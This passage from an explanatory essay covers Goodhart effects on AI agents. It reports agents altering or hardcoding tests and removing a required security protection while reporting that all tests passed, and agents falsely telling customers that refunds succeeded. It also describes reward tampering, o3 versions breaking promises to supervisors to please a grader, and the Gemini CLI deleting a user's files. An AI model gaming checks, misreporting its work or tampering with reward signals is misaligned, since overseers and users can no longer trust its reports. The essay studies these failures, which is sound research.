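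The calculation is less reassuring if recounting can't catch the remaining mistakes. An agent that suspects its camera or its memory gains little from recounting with the same equipment, but building something new could be worth more to it than a hundred recounts. To prevent this, a penalty on resource use has to cover the resources that people want the agent to leave alone. If it covers only the agent's own computing time, the agent could build a separate machine to do the checking and incur almost no penalty. But if the penalty is too high, the agent will stop before it has found ordinary mistakes.

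Another proposal is to put a time limit in the goal, for example "there are ten paperclips on the table at noon". After noon, the agent can't change whether there were ten, so it gains nothing by checking. This depends on the wording. "Make ten paperclips as soon as possible" encourages the agent to hurry, but once it has made them, it has nothing left to do except check them. "Be certain that there were ten at noon" lets the agent keep checking indefinitely.

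A time limit restricts how long the agent checks but not how much it uses, so a powerful agent could still seize a great deal of equipment before a noon deadline. An agent that doubts its memory may also doubt its clock. If there is a small chance that the clock is fast and noon hasn't arrived, another check still has a small expected benefit, so the agent has a reason to keep checking. A penalty for checking would help after noon, because another check is then useful only if the clock and the count are both wrong, and each is unlikely. Before noon, a check is useful if the count alone is wrong, so the penalty has to be large enough to restrain the agent without help from the time limit.

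## How optimising for a check separates it from the outcome

The potato test was as accurate on the twentieth batch as on the first, because the grower never chose a treatment for its effect on the test. An agent that looks for ways to pass a check makes it less accurate. Suppose a chlorine meter reads far too high for one treatment method in a thousand. An agent that picks a method at random will almost never choose that one, but an agent that tries all thousand and keeps the one with the highest reading probably will.

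### Four ways to get a high reading

Manheim and Garrabrant call the most basic mechanism regressional. Suppose an agent treats a hundred tanks of water and delivers the one with the highest chlorine reading. That tank probably has more chlorine than most, but its meter probably also reads too high, because both raise the reading.

To see how large this effect is, write the score as M = G + N, where G is the outcome and N is an error. Suppose G and N are independent and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A score of 4 could come from an outcome of 4 with no error, an outcome of 0 with an error of 4, or anything in between. The probability density of an outcome g with an error n is proportional to e^(−(g² + n²)/2), which makes an even split the likeliest. An outcome of 2 with an error of 2 is about 55 times as likely as an outcome of 4 with no error. So a score of 4 predicts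 an outcome of 2. In general,

predicted outcome = score × var(G) / (var(G) + var(N)).

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that choosing a different measure can't avoid this effect, since every inexact measure has some error. But the effect does little harm on its own. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* credits Garrabrant with observing that in a case like this, choosing the highest score is still the best way to get a high outcome. The agent only has to expect an outcome of 2 when it sees a score of 4.

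Selection does more damage when some scores are much less certain than others. In one of Arbital's examples, an agent has five options worth 10 each, which it estimates with a standard deviation of 2, and five worth −20 each, which it estimates with a standard deviation of 100. The estimates are unbiased, but the agent will choose a bad option about 90 per cent of the time because at least one of those five estimates is nearly always far too high.

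Another mechanism, which Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal, occurs when optimisation pushes the reading outside the range in which anyone has compared it with results. For example, earlier tanks may have had between 0.2 and 1 milligram of chlorine per litre, and more chlorine meant safer water within that range. An agent maximising the reading may reach 50, which kills the bacteria but makes the water unfit to drink. A check can fail this way because the people who set it fitted too simple a curve to their data, or because the relationship itself changes, as when the wind exceeds the speed that a gauge was built to measure.

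The causal mechanism depends on how the agent raises the reading. Pouring chlorine beside the probe raises it without changing the rest of the tank. Bringing 10,000 litres to half a milligram per litre takes 5 grams of chlorine, ignoring what the dirt uses up, while the ten litres around the probe need only 5 milligrams, a thousandth as much. An agent that tries to pass with as little chlorine as possible will therefore treat only the water around the probe. It can do this without intending to deceive anyone. It might have no concept of the rest of the tank, or the hatch might happen to be above the probe.

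In the adversarial mechanism, someone else has different goals from the instructor. If the instructor pays a contractor for every tank that passes, the contractor has a reason to find out where the probe is and can exploit any of the other mechanisms on purpose. The payment itself may create the conflict. In one story, which may be untrue, British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

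These mechanisms need different remedies. A more accurate meter reduces regressional error, but it doesn't help when chlorine is poured beside the probe, because it would accurately measure the high concentration there. Sampling the water at random places would help with that, even against a contractor, as long as the contractor can't predict the places.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The regressional case was mild because large errors were extremely rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values, though rare, are much more common than under a bell curve. To imitate this, suppose one meter in 1,000 is faulty and has errors with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1.

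| Score | Predicted outcome if all meters are sound | Predicted outcome if one in 1,000 is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 1.56 |
| 7 | 3.50 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 0.08 |

Up to a score of about 5, the faulty meters hardly matter. A score of 8, however, almost certainly comes from one of them and says very little about the tank. An agent that delivers the water with the highest score would do better to pass over an 8 and take a 5. (In this example, the predicted outcome slowly rises again at much higher scores. If the errors had a truly heavy tail, it would keep falling towards the average.)

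*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises mathematical work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka on the effects of selecting more strongly on a score. If the outcome has a heavier tail than the error (the difference between the score and the outcome), selection remains useful. As the error's tail becomes heavier relative to the outcome's, further selection becomes useless and then harmful. In the worst cases, the expected outcome falls without limit. The proofs cover only particular families of distributions.

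Selecting high scores can be worse than choosing at random only if the largest errors occur where the outcome is bad, as when an agent saves chlorine by treating only the water near the probe. If the error is independent of the outcome, a good outcome can only make a high score more likely, so selecting high scores can't lower the expected outcome below the average.

Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't find the turning point for a general-purpose AI system in advance, because they can't write down the true goal and so can't measure the errors. They regard the harmful case as a plausible default and call for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems. Being unable to measure the errors doesn't show that their distribution has a heavy tail, but Maier and colleagues also expect large errors because a proxy for a complex goal leaves out many things, and the error can grow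 along any of them.

### An apricot on a plate

An agent can pass a check without achieving the outcome because its reward depends on a signal of the outcome. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes an agent that is supposed to put an apricot on a plate. The agent sees the room through a camera, and a person presses a reward button whenever they see an apricot on the plate. This works as long as the agent can only get the reward by putting a real apricot there. It may stop working if the agent learns to make imitations that fool the person, or gains control of the button or its signal.

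Arbital formalises this with a small example. Let E₁ be 1 if there is an apricot on the plate and 0 otherwise, and let R be the reward signal. During training, the agent's actions are so limited that R always equals E₁. Later it gains new actions, some of which make R equal 1 more easily than supplying an apricot does. An agent that maximises R and an agent that maximises E₁ behave identically throughout training, so nothing in the training data favours one over the other. They behave differently only once the new actions are available.

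Arbital proposed this problem without testing it, but *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes experiments with a similar structure. In an earlier study by the same researchers, small agents received a reward for keeping their simulated needs satisfied. When they also had an easy action that reset those needs, they learned to use it and stopped solving the task, even though solving it would have earned more of the same reward. The new study replaced the hand-made reward with one found by searching for whatever best served the designer's goal. The reset was not available during the search. When the researchers added it and retrained the agents, the new reward did not prevent the same failure.

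### Goals about the world

The obvious answer is to give the agent a goal about the apricot instead of the reward signal. The agent would predict the results of each plan and choose the one most likely to put an apricot on the plate. If it considered holding a photograph of an apricot in front of the camera, it would predict that the camera would show an apricot but the plate would be empty, and it would reject the plan. As long as its predictions are correct, it has no reason to fool its own sensors.

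Designers still have to specify this goal using only signals. Every example they can show the agent is a camera image labelled by a person who also relied on looking. Both "there is an apricot on the plate" and "the person would see an apricot on the plate" fit all these examples. Arbital suggests treating the apricot as a hidden cause of the images, as statisticians do with causal models, and identifying it while the agent is passive and can't interfere. Nobody had a method for keeping the agent aimed at the right cause once it became more capable.

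A second signal that marks imitations would rule out some wrong goals, but the agent may eventually interfere with that signal too. Arbital considers training the agent in stages. Each stage gives it new ways to get the reward without an apricot, and in the early stages a signal marks each time it uses one of these methods. The designers then turn the signal off and see whether the agent has learned to avoid such methods in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote part of the page, suspects that the agent might learn only not to interfere with its own reward. If someone else began tampering with the button, he would have more hope for an agent that had identified the apricot as its goal.

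Even an agent with exactly the right goal has to estimate success from its beliefs about the world, and that estimate is a proxy. When it searches many plans for the one with the highest estimate, it tends to find plans it overrates, as with the uncertain options above. A better goal removes the incentive to fake the evidence, but the search can still favour plans that look good because of errors in the agent's beliefs. The agent can also be honestly mistaken about whether its chosen plan worked.

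### A bound on the gap between verified and true reward

Optimising for a nearly correct check may do only a little harm. Ding and Wang (2026) prove a result of this kind in *Grounded Scaling*, under three assumptions. V is the distribution of outcomes according to the verifier (the check that supplies the reward), and V* is the true distribution.

- V is close to V*. Specifically, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of V from V*, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most ε.
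- Training optimises the average reward under V, not under V*.
- Every reward lies between −C and C.

The average reward according to the verifier can then exceed the true average by at most

C√(2ε).

The proof first shows that the average of a bounded reward can change only as much as the probabilities do. It then uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, to limit how much the probabilities can differ for a given ε.

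For example, suppose a clean tank earns 1 and a contaminated one earns −1. The check passes 95 per cent of tanks, but only 90 per cent are clean. Then ε is about 0.017, and the theorem limits the gap to about 0.18. The average reward is 0.9 according to the check but 0.8 in fact, so the actual gap is 0.1.

Now suppose the agent learns to dose the water beside the probe. The check passes 99 per cent of the agent's tanks, but only 10 per cent are clean. The divergence rises to about 2.2, and the formula gives a limit of about 2.1. That limit is useless because rewards between −1 and 1 cannot differ by more than 2. The theorem is still true, but the value of ε measured before training no longer applies.

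The first assumption therefore holds under optimisation only if it is true of every behaviour that training might produce. Measuring the verifier on ordinary work can't establish this, because optimisation moves the agent towards the behaviour that the verifier overrates most. Ding and Wang seem to recognise the problem, since they write that better verifiers help by lowering ε "faster than the model overfits the proxy". That comparison would be unnecessary if ε stayed fixed. In practice, someone would have to keep measuring ε as the agent changes, using checks that the agent isn't being trained to pass.

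### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy reach a much more pessimistic result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). Their agent knows exactly how the world works and chooses the policy that maximises a proxy reward. The designer's true reward is a different function, and both rewards depend only on the outcome.

They define catastrophe by comparing an agent that acts at random with a capable agent that pursues a random goal. A robot controlled by a random neural network will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random goal would rearrange the world to suit it, which would probably be terrible for people. They call a result catastrophic if it is worse than a chosen threshold between these two outcomes. Random action stays above the threshold, so in their model the danger comes from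 competence.

The theorem gives a minimum for how much information the proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold T:

information ≥ (1/p) × d(T, q).

Here q is a number slightly above the average value that results from maximising a random goal, and d(T, q) measures in bits how far the threshold is above it:

d(T, q) = T log₂(T/q) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − q)).

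The other quantity, p, is the probability that a capable agent can bring about a particular outcome it aims at, for the outcome where that probability is highest. It matters because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. If only one in a million is, the proxy has to identify about a million safe outcomes so that one of them will probably be available.

How much information the proxy needs depends heavily on T, q and p. With T at 0.5, q at 0.01 and p at one in a billion, it needs about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. That is a lot to specify about someone's preferences, but developers routinely train on far more data. Marklund and colleagues suggest millions or billions of terabytes for a realistic coding agent, because specifying even one outcome might take terabytes. But for d(T, q) alone to reach one terabyte with T at 0.5, q would have to be about 2 to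 the power of minus sixteen trillion. Their estimate therefore holds only if maximising a random goal leaves practically nothing of value.

An equally important assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is bad learns nothing about the others. Human preferences aren't like this, since someone who objects to one explosion will object to most others. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may hardly reduce the information required, because if similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together, a whole group is no easier to reach than one of its members. They leave other forms of generalisation to future work. If a few principles can describe most of what people care about across very different outcomes, the required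 information could be much smaller.

The paper also contains a more hopeful theorem, called Goldilocks' Law. It concerns an agent that pursues the proxy but is penalised for moving away from the harmless policies. For any limit on information, there is some proxy and some strength of optimisation for which the agent does better than the best uninformed policy. The proof requires only that some of the harmless policies sometimes turn out better than others. It doesn't show how to find a suitable strength.

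### When maximising a proxy makes things worse

Philosophers have asked what must be true of our values for proxies to fail in this way. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines an influential model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in which the value of the world depends on several features, the proxy includes only some of them, and resources are limited. An agent that fully maximises the proxy reduces every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources spent on that feature could have raised the proxy instead.

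It doesn't follow that the world gets worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a mathematical condition under which true value falls as low as one likes, provided that some neglected feature can fall far enough. Neth objects that the condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because neglected features may not be able to fall that far. In his example, value is happiness plus beauty, neither can go below zero, and resources restrict them to combinations with

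2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20.

Maximising happiness alone produces about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. The world's value drops from 6 to 4.25 if it started with 3 units of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started with 2 of each. The condition holds in both cases. It is also too strong, because it excludes every view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can clearly fail on those views too.

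Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some feature the proxy leaves out is above its minimum now, and any state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present. Maximising the proxy must then eventually make things worse than they are now. The condition seems plausible for many values but has to be argued case by case. The result also concerns only the long run and doesn't establish how soon the harm begins. Until then, a proxy may do a lot of good, and it may be worth using if the burden of measuring the real value would outweigh the loss from using the proxy.

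The tank fits this model if the features are the chlorine near the probe and the chlorine everywhere else. With a limited supply, an agent that maximises the reading puts all of it near the probe. But the check only requires half a milligram per litre. Once the reading reaches that level, the agent has no reason to take chlorine from the rest of the tank, unless it is also trying to save chlorine. A pass mark is therefore safer than an instruction to get the highest score, unless the agent is trying to pass with as few resources as possible.

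Neth's most practical remedy is to stop optimising when true value begins to fall, then look for a better proxy. He notes that this requires knowing whether true value is rising or falling, though not by how much. So someone still needs evidence about the outcome that doesn't come from the proxy. In the heart drug trial, that evidence came only from deaths among the patients.

### Coding tests that contradict the task

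Programming provides some of the clearest evidence on how AI agents treat checks, because tests can score their work automatically. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents pass a test without doing the task as instructed. It takes tasks from two existing collections and changes the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. An agent can pass only by violating the instructions, so its pass rate is also its "cheating rate". On ordinary tasks, a researcher would have to inspect each program to distinguish a false pass from a correct one.

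*SpecGuard* (2026) reports that agents in this situation commonly alter the tests or write the expected answers into their programs instead of pointing out the contradiction. In one example, an agent removed a security protection the task had told it to keep, then reported that all tests passed. The report was true, but an instructor might easily have taken it to mean that the program did what the task asked.

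These experiments show what agents do when they can't both pass the tests and follow the instructions. They don't measure how often agents' ordinary work is wrong. But tests and instructions sometimes conflict by accident, and *SpecGuard* presents a way to look for such conflicts before the agent starts. One AI system translates the instructions into a formal specification without seeing the tests, another translates the tests, and a proof checker certifies any contradiction between them. The certificate is only as reliable as the translations, but the agent's efforts to pass the tests don't affect it.

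### Models that follow the grader

Developers also use such checks to train AI models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the kinds of behaviour that score well more common. The grader may be a set of tests or another model.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how this can spread traits that nobody meant to reward. They derive the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. In a simple version, one round of training changes how common a trait is by

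covariance of trait and reward / average reward.

Suppose half of a model's programs are written only to pass the tests, and 60 per cent of them do. The other half are written to solve the stated problem, and 40 per cent of them pass. If training makes each kind more common in proportion to its average reward, the share written only to pass the tests rises from 50 to 60 per cent in one round and, if the pass rates stay the same, to 98 per cent after ten. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their equation closely matched the changes they observed when training language models.

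A model might also learn, more generally, to work out what its grader rewards. This is hard to detect because a model that does what the grader rewards behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded a certain programming style and users preferred the opposite style. In the other, the preferences were reversed. If each copy then writes programs in the style its supposed grader rewards, the model gives more weight to the grader than to users.

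The researchers put the preferences in training documents because a model might disbelieve a claim in its instructions or recognise it as a test. They used two opposing authorities because a model might start using a style just from having read a lot about it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, explains that this design also addresses the possibility that the model infers that users share the grader's taste.

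Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones, averaged over 14 programming evaluations. Their responses to conflicts between other authorities changed comparatively little. In a second experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could complete its task only by using it.

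| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke the promise about 87 per cent of the time before it read any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewarded task completion changed little. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made the model far more honest. This is encouraging only if the model keeps believing that a grader is watching and rewards honesty.

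Højmark and colleagues applied their method to models with known tendencies to check that it measures what they intended. The open model gpt-oss-120b showed an average gap of 33 percentage points in the grader's favour. A version that another group had trained to exploit its tests showed a gap of 86 points. The researchers trained other versions to please either users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on a set of short programming tasks each showed the largest gap for the authority it was trained to please.

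A model that follows its grader may be difficult to correct. If it behaves badly and developers train it not to, it may learn only that this behaviour now earns a low score. It may also do well on honesty tests for the same reason it does well on other tests, so a good result gives developers less reason to trust it when nobody is grading.

It isn't yet clear how common this tendency is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The effect did not appear. This was one person's project on a training course, but the result is a reason not to assume that every model trained this way learns to follow its grader.

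Differences in training may explain the conflicting results. A habit that suits one kind of task earns rewards only on that kind, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help on every task. *Physics of RL* explores this idea with a simple mathematical model, in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it is very rare at the start. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to test explanations that researchers have mostly argued about in words. To test this explanation directly, researchers could train copies of the same model on more and less varied tasks, then compare how closely each copy follows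 its grader.

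## What follows when an agent wrongly believes an action worked

An agent that wrongly believes it has finished will stop, and the harm is limited to whatever the unfinished job leaves behind. If it has more steps to carry out, it goes on to the next one, and it can add to the harm even by doing that step correctly. Suppose the agent with the water tank also has to pump the water, once it is safe, into a reservoir that holds 90,000 litres of clean water. If the chlorine failed but the agent believes it worked, pumping in the tank's 10,000 litres may contaminate all 100,000.

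In planning, an action's preconditions are the conditions that must hold for it to work as intended. In most plans, the earlier steps are meant to establish the preconditions of later ones. An agent that believes an earlier step worked therefore assumes that the next step's precondition holds. For example, the robot that slides along a surface into a hole relies on having touched the surface first.

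The same thing happens in ordinary software. Microsoft's *When you want to copy a file into a folder* (2009) describes a customer's script for setting up office computers, which tried to copy a sample document into a folder before creating the folder. If the folder doesn't exist, the Windows copy command uses the folder's name for the copied file, so the script created a file with that name and gave no error. Nobody noticed the problem until another program tried to open the folder and failed. The customer had assumed that the copy would fail if the folder was missing, and fixed the script by swapping the two steps.

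### The Gemini CLI incident

Gemini CLI is a Google program that lets a language model run commands on the user's computer. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, reported that it had destroyed his files. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the incident to 21 July and names Gupta as the source, so the details below are his account.

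As WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) retells it, Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new folder. The agent correctly replied that it couldn't rename a folder from inside it, and proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files.

| Command | What the agent took to be true afterwards | What happened, according to Gupta |
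|---|---|---|
| Create the new folder | The folder exists | The command failed, and there was no folder |
| Move the files into the new folder | The files are in the folder | Windows gave each file the folder's name, and each file overwrote the one before |
| Move the files back, after Gupta couldn't find the folder | The files are back where they started | There was no folder to move them from |

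The agent then told Gupta that it had lost his data. The second command would have been correct if the first had worked. The attempt to undo the damage failed because it relied on the same false belief.

Gupta attributes the loss to the lack of a "read-after-write" check, which means looking at the disk after a command that should have changed it. If the agent had listed the folders after the first command, it would have seen that the new folder was missing while every file was still intact. The same check after the second command would have revealed the loss but not prevented it. The check is worthwhile even if failures are rare. If creating a folder fails one time in a thousand, and the files took ten hours to make, then moving them without checking loses an average of 36 seconds of work, while listing the folders takes about a second.

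The overwriting is the most doubtful part of the account, and readers of Gupta's post questioned it on the forum Hacker News. One quoted Gupta's own warning that he knew almost nothing about Windows commands and had written the technical analysis with the help of AI. Another wrote that Windows stops with an error if a command tries to move several files to a single file name. A third pointed out that if the files had overwritten one another, the last one should have remained under the folder's name, but the later listing showed no such file.

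It remains unclear how the files disappeared, because Microsoft's documentation doesn't describe a series of silent overwrites. According to Microsoft, the standard move command asks before it overwrites a file, unless it runs from a batch script. *Move-Item*, Microsoft's page on the equivalent PowerShell command, describes what happens when several files are sent to a missing folder. The first file takes the folder's name, and the command then gives an error because that name is in use. Even the failure of the first command is partly an inference, since the agent said only that the command had "likely failed silently". But none of the objections contradicts the claim that the agent acted on a folder whose existence it had not confirmed.

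An agent can also form a false belief when its tools do report failures. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) had language models control a simulated household robot. Each tool returned a message in words. The grasping tool, for example, reported a failure if the object was out of reach or the robot was already holding something. No separate program recorded where things were, so the model had to track their locations from these messages. At the end of each task, the model stated whether it had succeeded, and the researchers compared its answer with the actual state of the simulated house. They list hallucinations about success among the main weaknesses they found.

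### Twenty requests in a row

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured how often undetected mistakes affect programming agents' later work. (This is Arpit Gupta of Amazon, not the Gupta who lost his files.) Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source projects. Each request is for a change that the project's developers once made. A language model wrote the requests from the tests the developers had added at the time, and the agents never saw those tests.

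An agent worked on each request in a new conversation, starting from the code left from the previous request. It could write and run its own tests, and it submitted its work when it believed the request was complete. The researchers then ran the hidden tests and issued the next request without telling the agent the result. They call a submission that fails the hidden tests for its request a "silent miss". The agent doesn't remember earlier requests, so a mistake carries over only through the code, and nothing in the code shows which parts are wrong.

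Ten models attempted every chain eight times. The results include four rates that are easy to mix up.

| What the rate measures | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Requests completed when taken singly | 95% | 93–97% |
| Requests completed within chains | 74% | 66–84% |
| Chains whose final program passed every hidden test | 51% | 39–67% |
| Chains with no miss and no broken test at any point | 39% | 28–56% |

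The first rate covers requests that start from code known to pass its tests, while the second covers requests that start from code that may already contain mistakes. The second rate also seems to count some requests as failures only because an earlier request left a test broken. Claude Fable 5, for example, completed 73 per cent of requests within chains. But when Cuadron and Gupta grouped requests by the number of earlier failures they built on, it succeeded on 81 per cent even in the worst group.

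### Comparison with simple compounding

If an agent completes 95 per cent of requests and the results are independent, its chance of completing 20 in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. This is close to the 39 per cent of chains in which nothing went wrong. Cuadron and Gupta found that compounding each model's failure rate of 3 to 6 per cent per request reproduces the share of chains in which nothing went wrong. The 51 per cent figure is higher because it includes chains in which a later request repaired an agent's mistake.

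The fall from 95 to 51 per cent is therefore no larger than ordinary compounding would produce, so it isn't evidence that one mistake leads to others. The 39 per cent isn't evidence of this either. If an agent misses 5 per cent of requests while the code is sound and 10 per cent after its first miss, its chance of a perfect chain is still 36 per cent, because the higher rate applies only after a miss. However, the average number of misses per chain rises from 1 to about 1.4.

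The agreement with simple compounding is also partly a coincidence, because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent completes 99 per cent of the requests in half of the chains and 91 per cent in the other half. The average is still 95 per cent, but the agent would complete 48 per cent of chains without a miss. Some chains in BOBA-Bench are indeed harder than others. On the first attempt, 16 per cent of chains were completed by all ten models, and another 16 per cent by none. If the models' results had been independent, each of these groups would have contained less than one chain on average.

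The evidence that mistakes lead to further mistakes comes from comparing requests with different numbers of earlier failures beneath them.

| Earlier requests still failing | Average failure rate of the next request | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 3.5–9.3% |
| One | 11.7% | 6.4–15.8% |
| Two | 17.6% | 8.1–24.1% |
| Three or more | 26.4% | 17.1–38.9% |

Agents fail nearly twice as often on requests that build on one undetected mistake as on requests that build on none, partly because requests that follow such a mistake tend to be harder. To control for difficulty, Cuadron and Gupta also gave agents the same requests starting from the developers' own code. The agents still failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often when they started from the code with the mistake.

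Another possible explanation is that agents write code that is hard to build on, even when it is correct. To test this, the researchers had agents continue from either their own code or the developers', after both had passed the hidden tests. Agents did only about one point worse on their own code, and the largest gap for any model was under four points. So most of the extra failures come from the mistakes themselves.

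These mistakes also tend to last. Agents eventually repaired only 14 to 33 per cent of the tests that failed. For all but one of the models, the most common cause of failure was breaking something unrelated to the request. (A language model assigned the causes, so this finding is less certain than the test results.) An agent that tests only the feature it just wrote would not notice such a mistake, which may be one reason agents' own tests barely reduced their chance of a miss.

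The hidden tests are themselves only a proxy for what users want. No human has yet reviewed the requests for fairness, and two models that tried them separately never solved about a fifth of them. Those unsolved requests don't explain the results, because agents working through the chains completed them only slightly less often than the others. In a typical chain, the longest sequence in which each request uses something an earlier one introduced has about six links, so a mistake can leave many later requests unaffected. It might do more damage in a task where every step depends on the one before.

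### Reviewing finished work

Having an agent review each piece of work before anyone builds on it helps only if the agent can tell correct work from wrong, and the ten models Cuadron and Gupta tested could barely do so. Each model reviewed 2,180 programs and could write and run tests. Half the programs were wrong, and each wrong program had a correct counterpart that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewers were right 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

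Seven of the ten models accepted 77 to 95 per cent of the wrong programs, while the other three, all from OpenAI, rejected 41 to 58 per cent of the correct ones. These three accepted 68 to 82 per cent of their own wrong programs, but only 37 to 52 per cent of the wrong programs that other models had written.

The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, accepted about 92 per cent of correct programs and 77 per cent of wrong ones. Its acceptance multiplied the odds that a program was correct by only 1.2, compared with 9.5 for a pass on the potato test. If 95 per cent of programs are correct before the review, about 96 per cent of those that pass it are correct. A reviewer like this finds few of the mistakes that later requests would build on. Being told by someone outside that the work has failed, even without details, is more useful, but it also leaves most mistakes in place.

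### How often agents report success after failing

Agents make similar mistakes when they deal with customers. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 9,876 records of agents handling simulated requests for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The agents used models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In one kind of failure, the agent tells the customer that a refund has gone through when the company's database has no record of it.

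Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 36 per cent ended in a false success and 44 per cent in an honest admission or a handover to a person. Advani classified the remaining fifth as ambiguous. The proportions varied greatly between the three businesses.

| Business | Runs | Failures | False successes, as a share of failures | False successes, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
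| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also see and change the state of the system. A customer who sees that the phone still doesn't work can say so before the agent closes the case, which might explain the low figure. But Advani treats this as an observation, not a demonstrated cause. The 3 per cent is only 15 cases, and the telecom tasks differ from the others in many other ways.

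The classification relied on the wording of each agent's last message, with phrases such as "all set" counting as claims of success. People who read 200 of the messages agreed with the classification 91.5 per cent of the time. The wording doesn't show whether an agent believed what it wrote, so the figures may include some deliberate deception as well as honest mistakes. The share of failures in which the agent claimed success ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers. In its reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to argue that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

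Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps for shopping, payments and music. Agents recorded success or failure in a database, so the classification didn't depend on wording. The agent claimed success in 76 per cent of the 1,879 failed runs where it recorded a result. This is weak evidence about current agents, because GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, the models used, were all at least two years old by late 2026. The figure also covers only two of the four agent designs in the data, because the other two recorded success every time they finished.

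Companies often have another language model read such records and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried five judges with several sets of instructions, and sometimes gave them the full task specification. He scored them by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. No judge exceeded 0.65 on the customer-service records.

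The judges mostly relied on how confident the agent sounded. They rated runs that ended with a confident claim as more successful than runs that ended with an admission of failure, whatever had happened. Most of these judges were older models, but the reviewers in BOBA-Bench were much newer and did little better than chance, so the models' age alone probably doesn't explain the poor results.

A simple statistical program that looked for telltale words scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If people reviewed the 10 per cent of runs it rated most suspicious, they would catch 72 per cent of the false successes, compared with 13 per cent for the best judge. But half of those runs would be false alarms, and the program's score fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on shop tasks, or the reverse. It was also easily misled by confident wording, changing its verdict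 in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases when Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style. Like the judges, it reads only what the agent wrote and does not check the company's database to see whether the refund exists.

### Believing that a successful action failed

Wrongly believing that an action failed can do as much harm as wrongly believing it worked. Suppose an agent tells a bank to pay a supplier 400 euros. The bank makes the payment, but its reply gets lost. The agent waits, concludes that the payment failed, and sends the instruction again, so the supplier receives 800 euros.

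The agent can't avoid this by thinking harder, because a lost instruction and a lost reply look the same to it. Suppose it sends a bank 10,000 payment instructions, and one message in a hundred is lost in each direction. The bank never receives 100 of the instructions. It carries out the other 9,900, but 99 of its replies are lost. The agent therefore gets no reply in 199 cases, and the bank has already paid in 99 of them. Retrying once in all 199 cases would reduce the number of unpaid suppliers from 100 to about one, but about 98 suppliers would be paid twice.

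The usual remedy is to make the action idempotent, so that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Flushing a clear toilet is idempotent, but flipping a lock isn't, because the second flip undoes the first. An agent can make a payment idempotent by attaching a unique reference to it, if the bank keeps a list of the references it has processed. When the bank receives the same reference again, it repeats its earlier reply without moving the money again. The agent can then keep sending the instruction until it receives an answer, without needing to know whether the instruction or the reply was lost.

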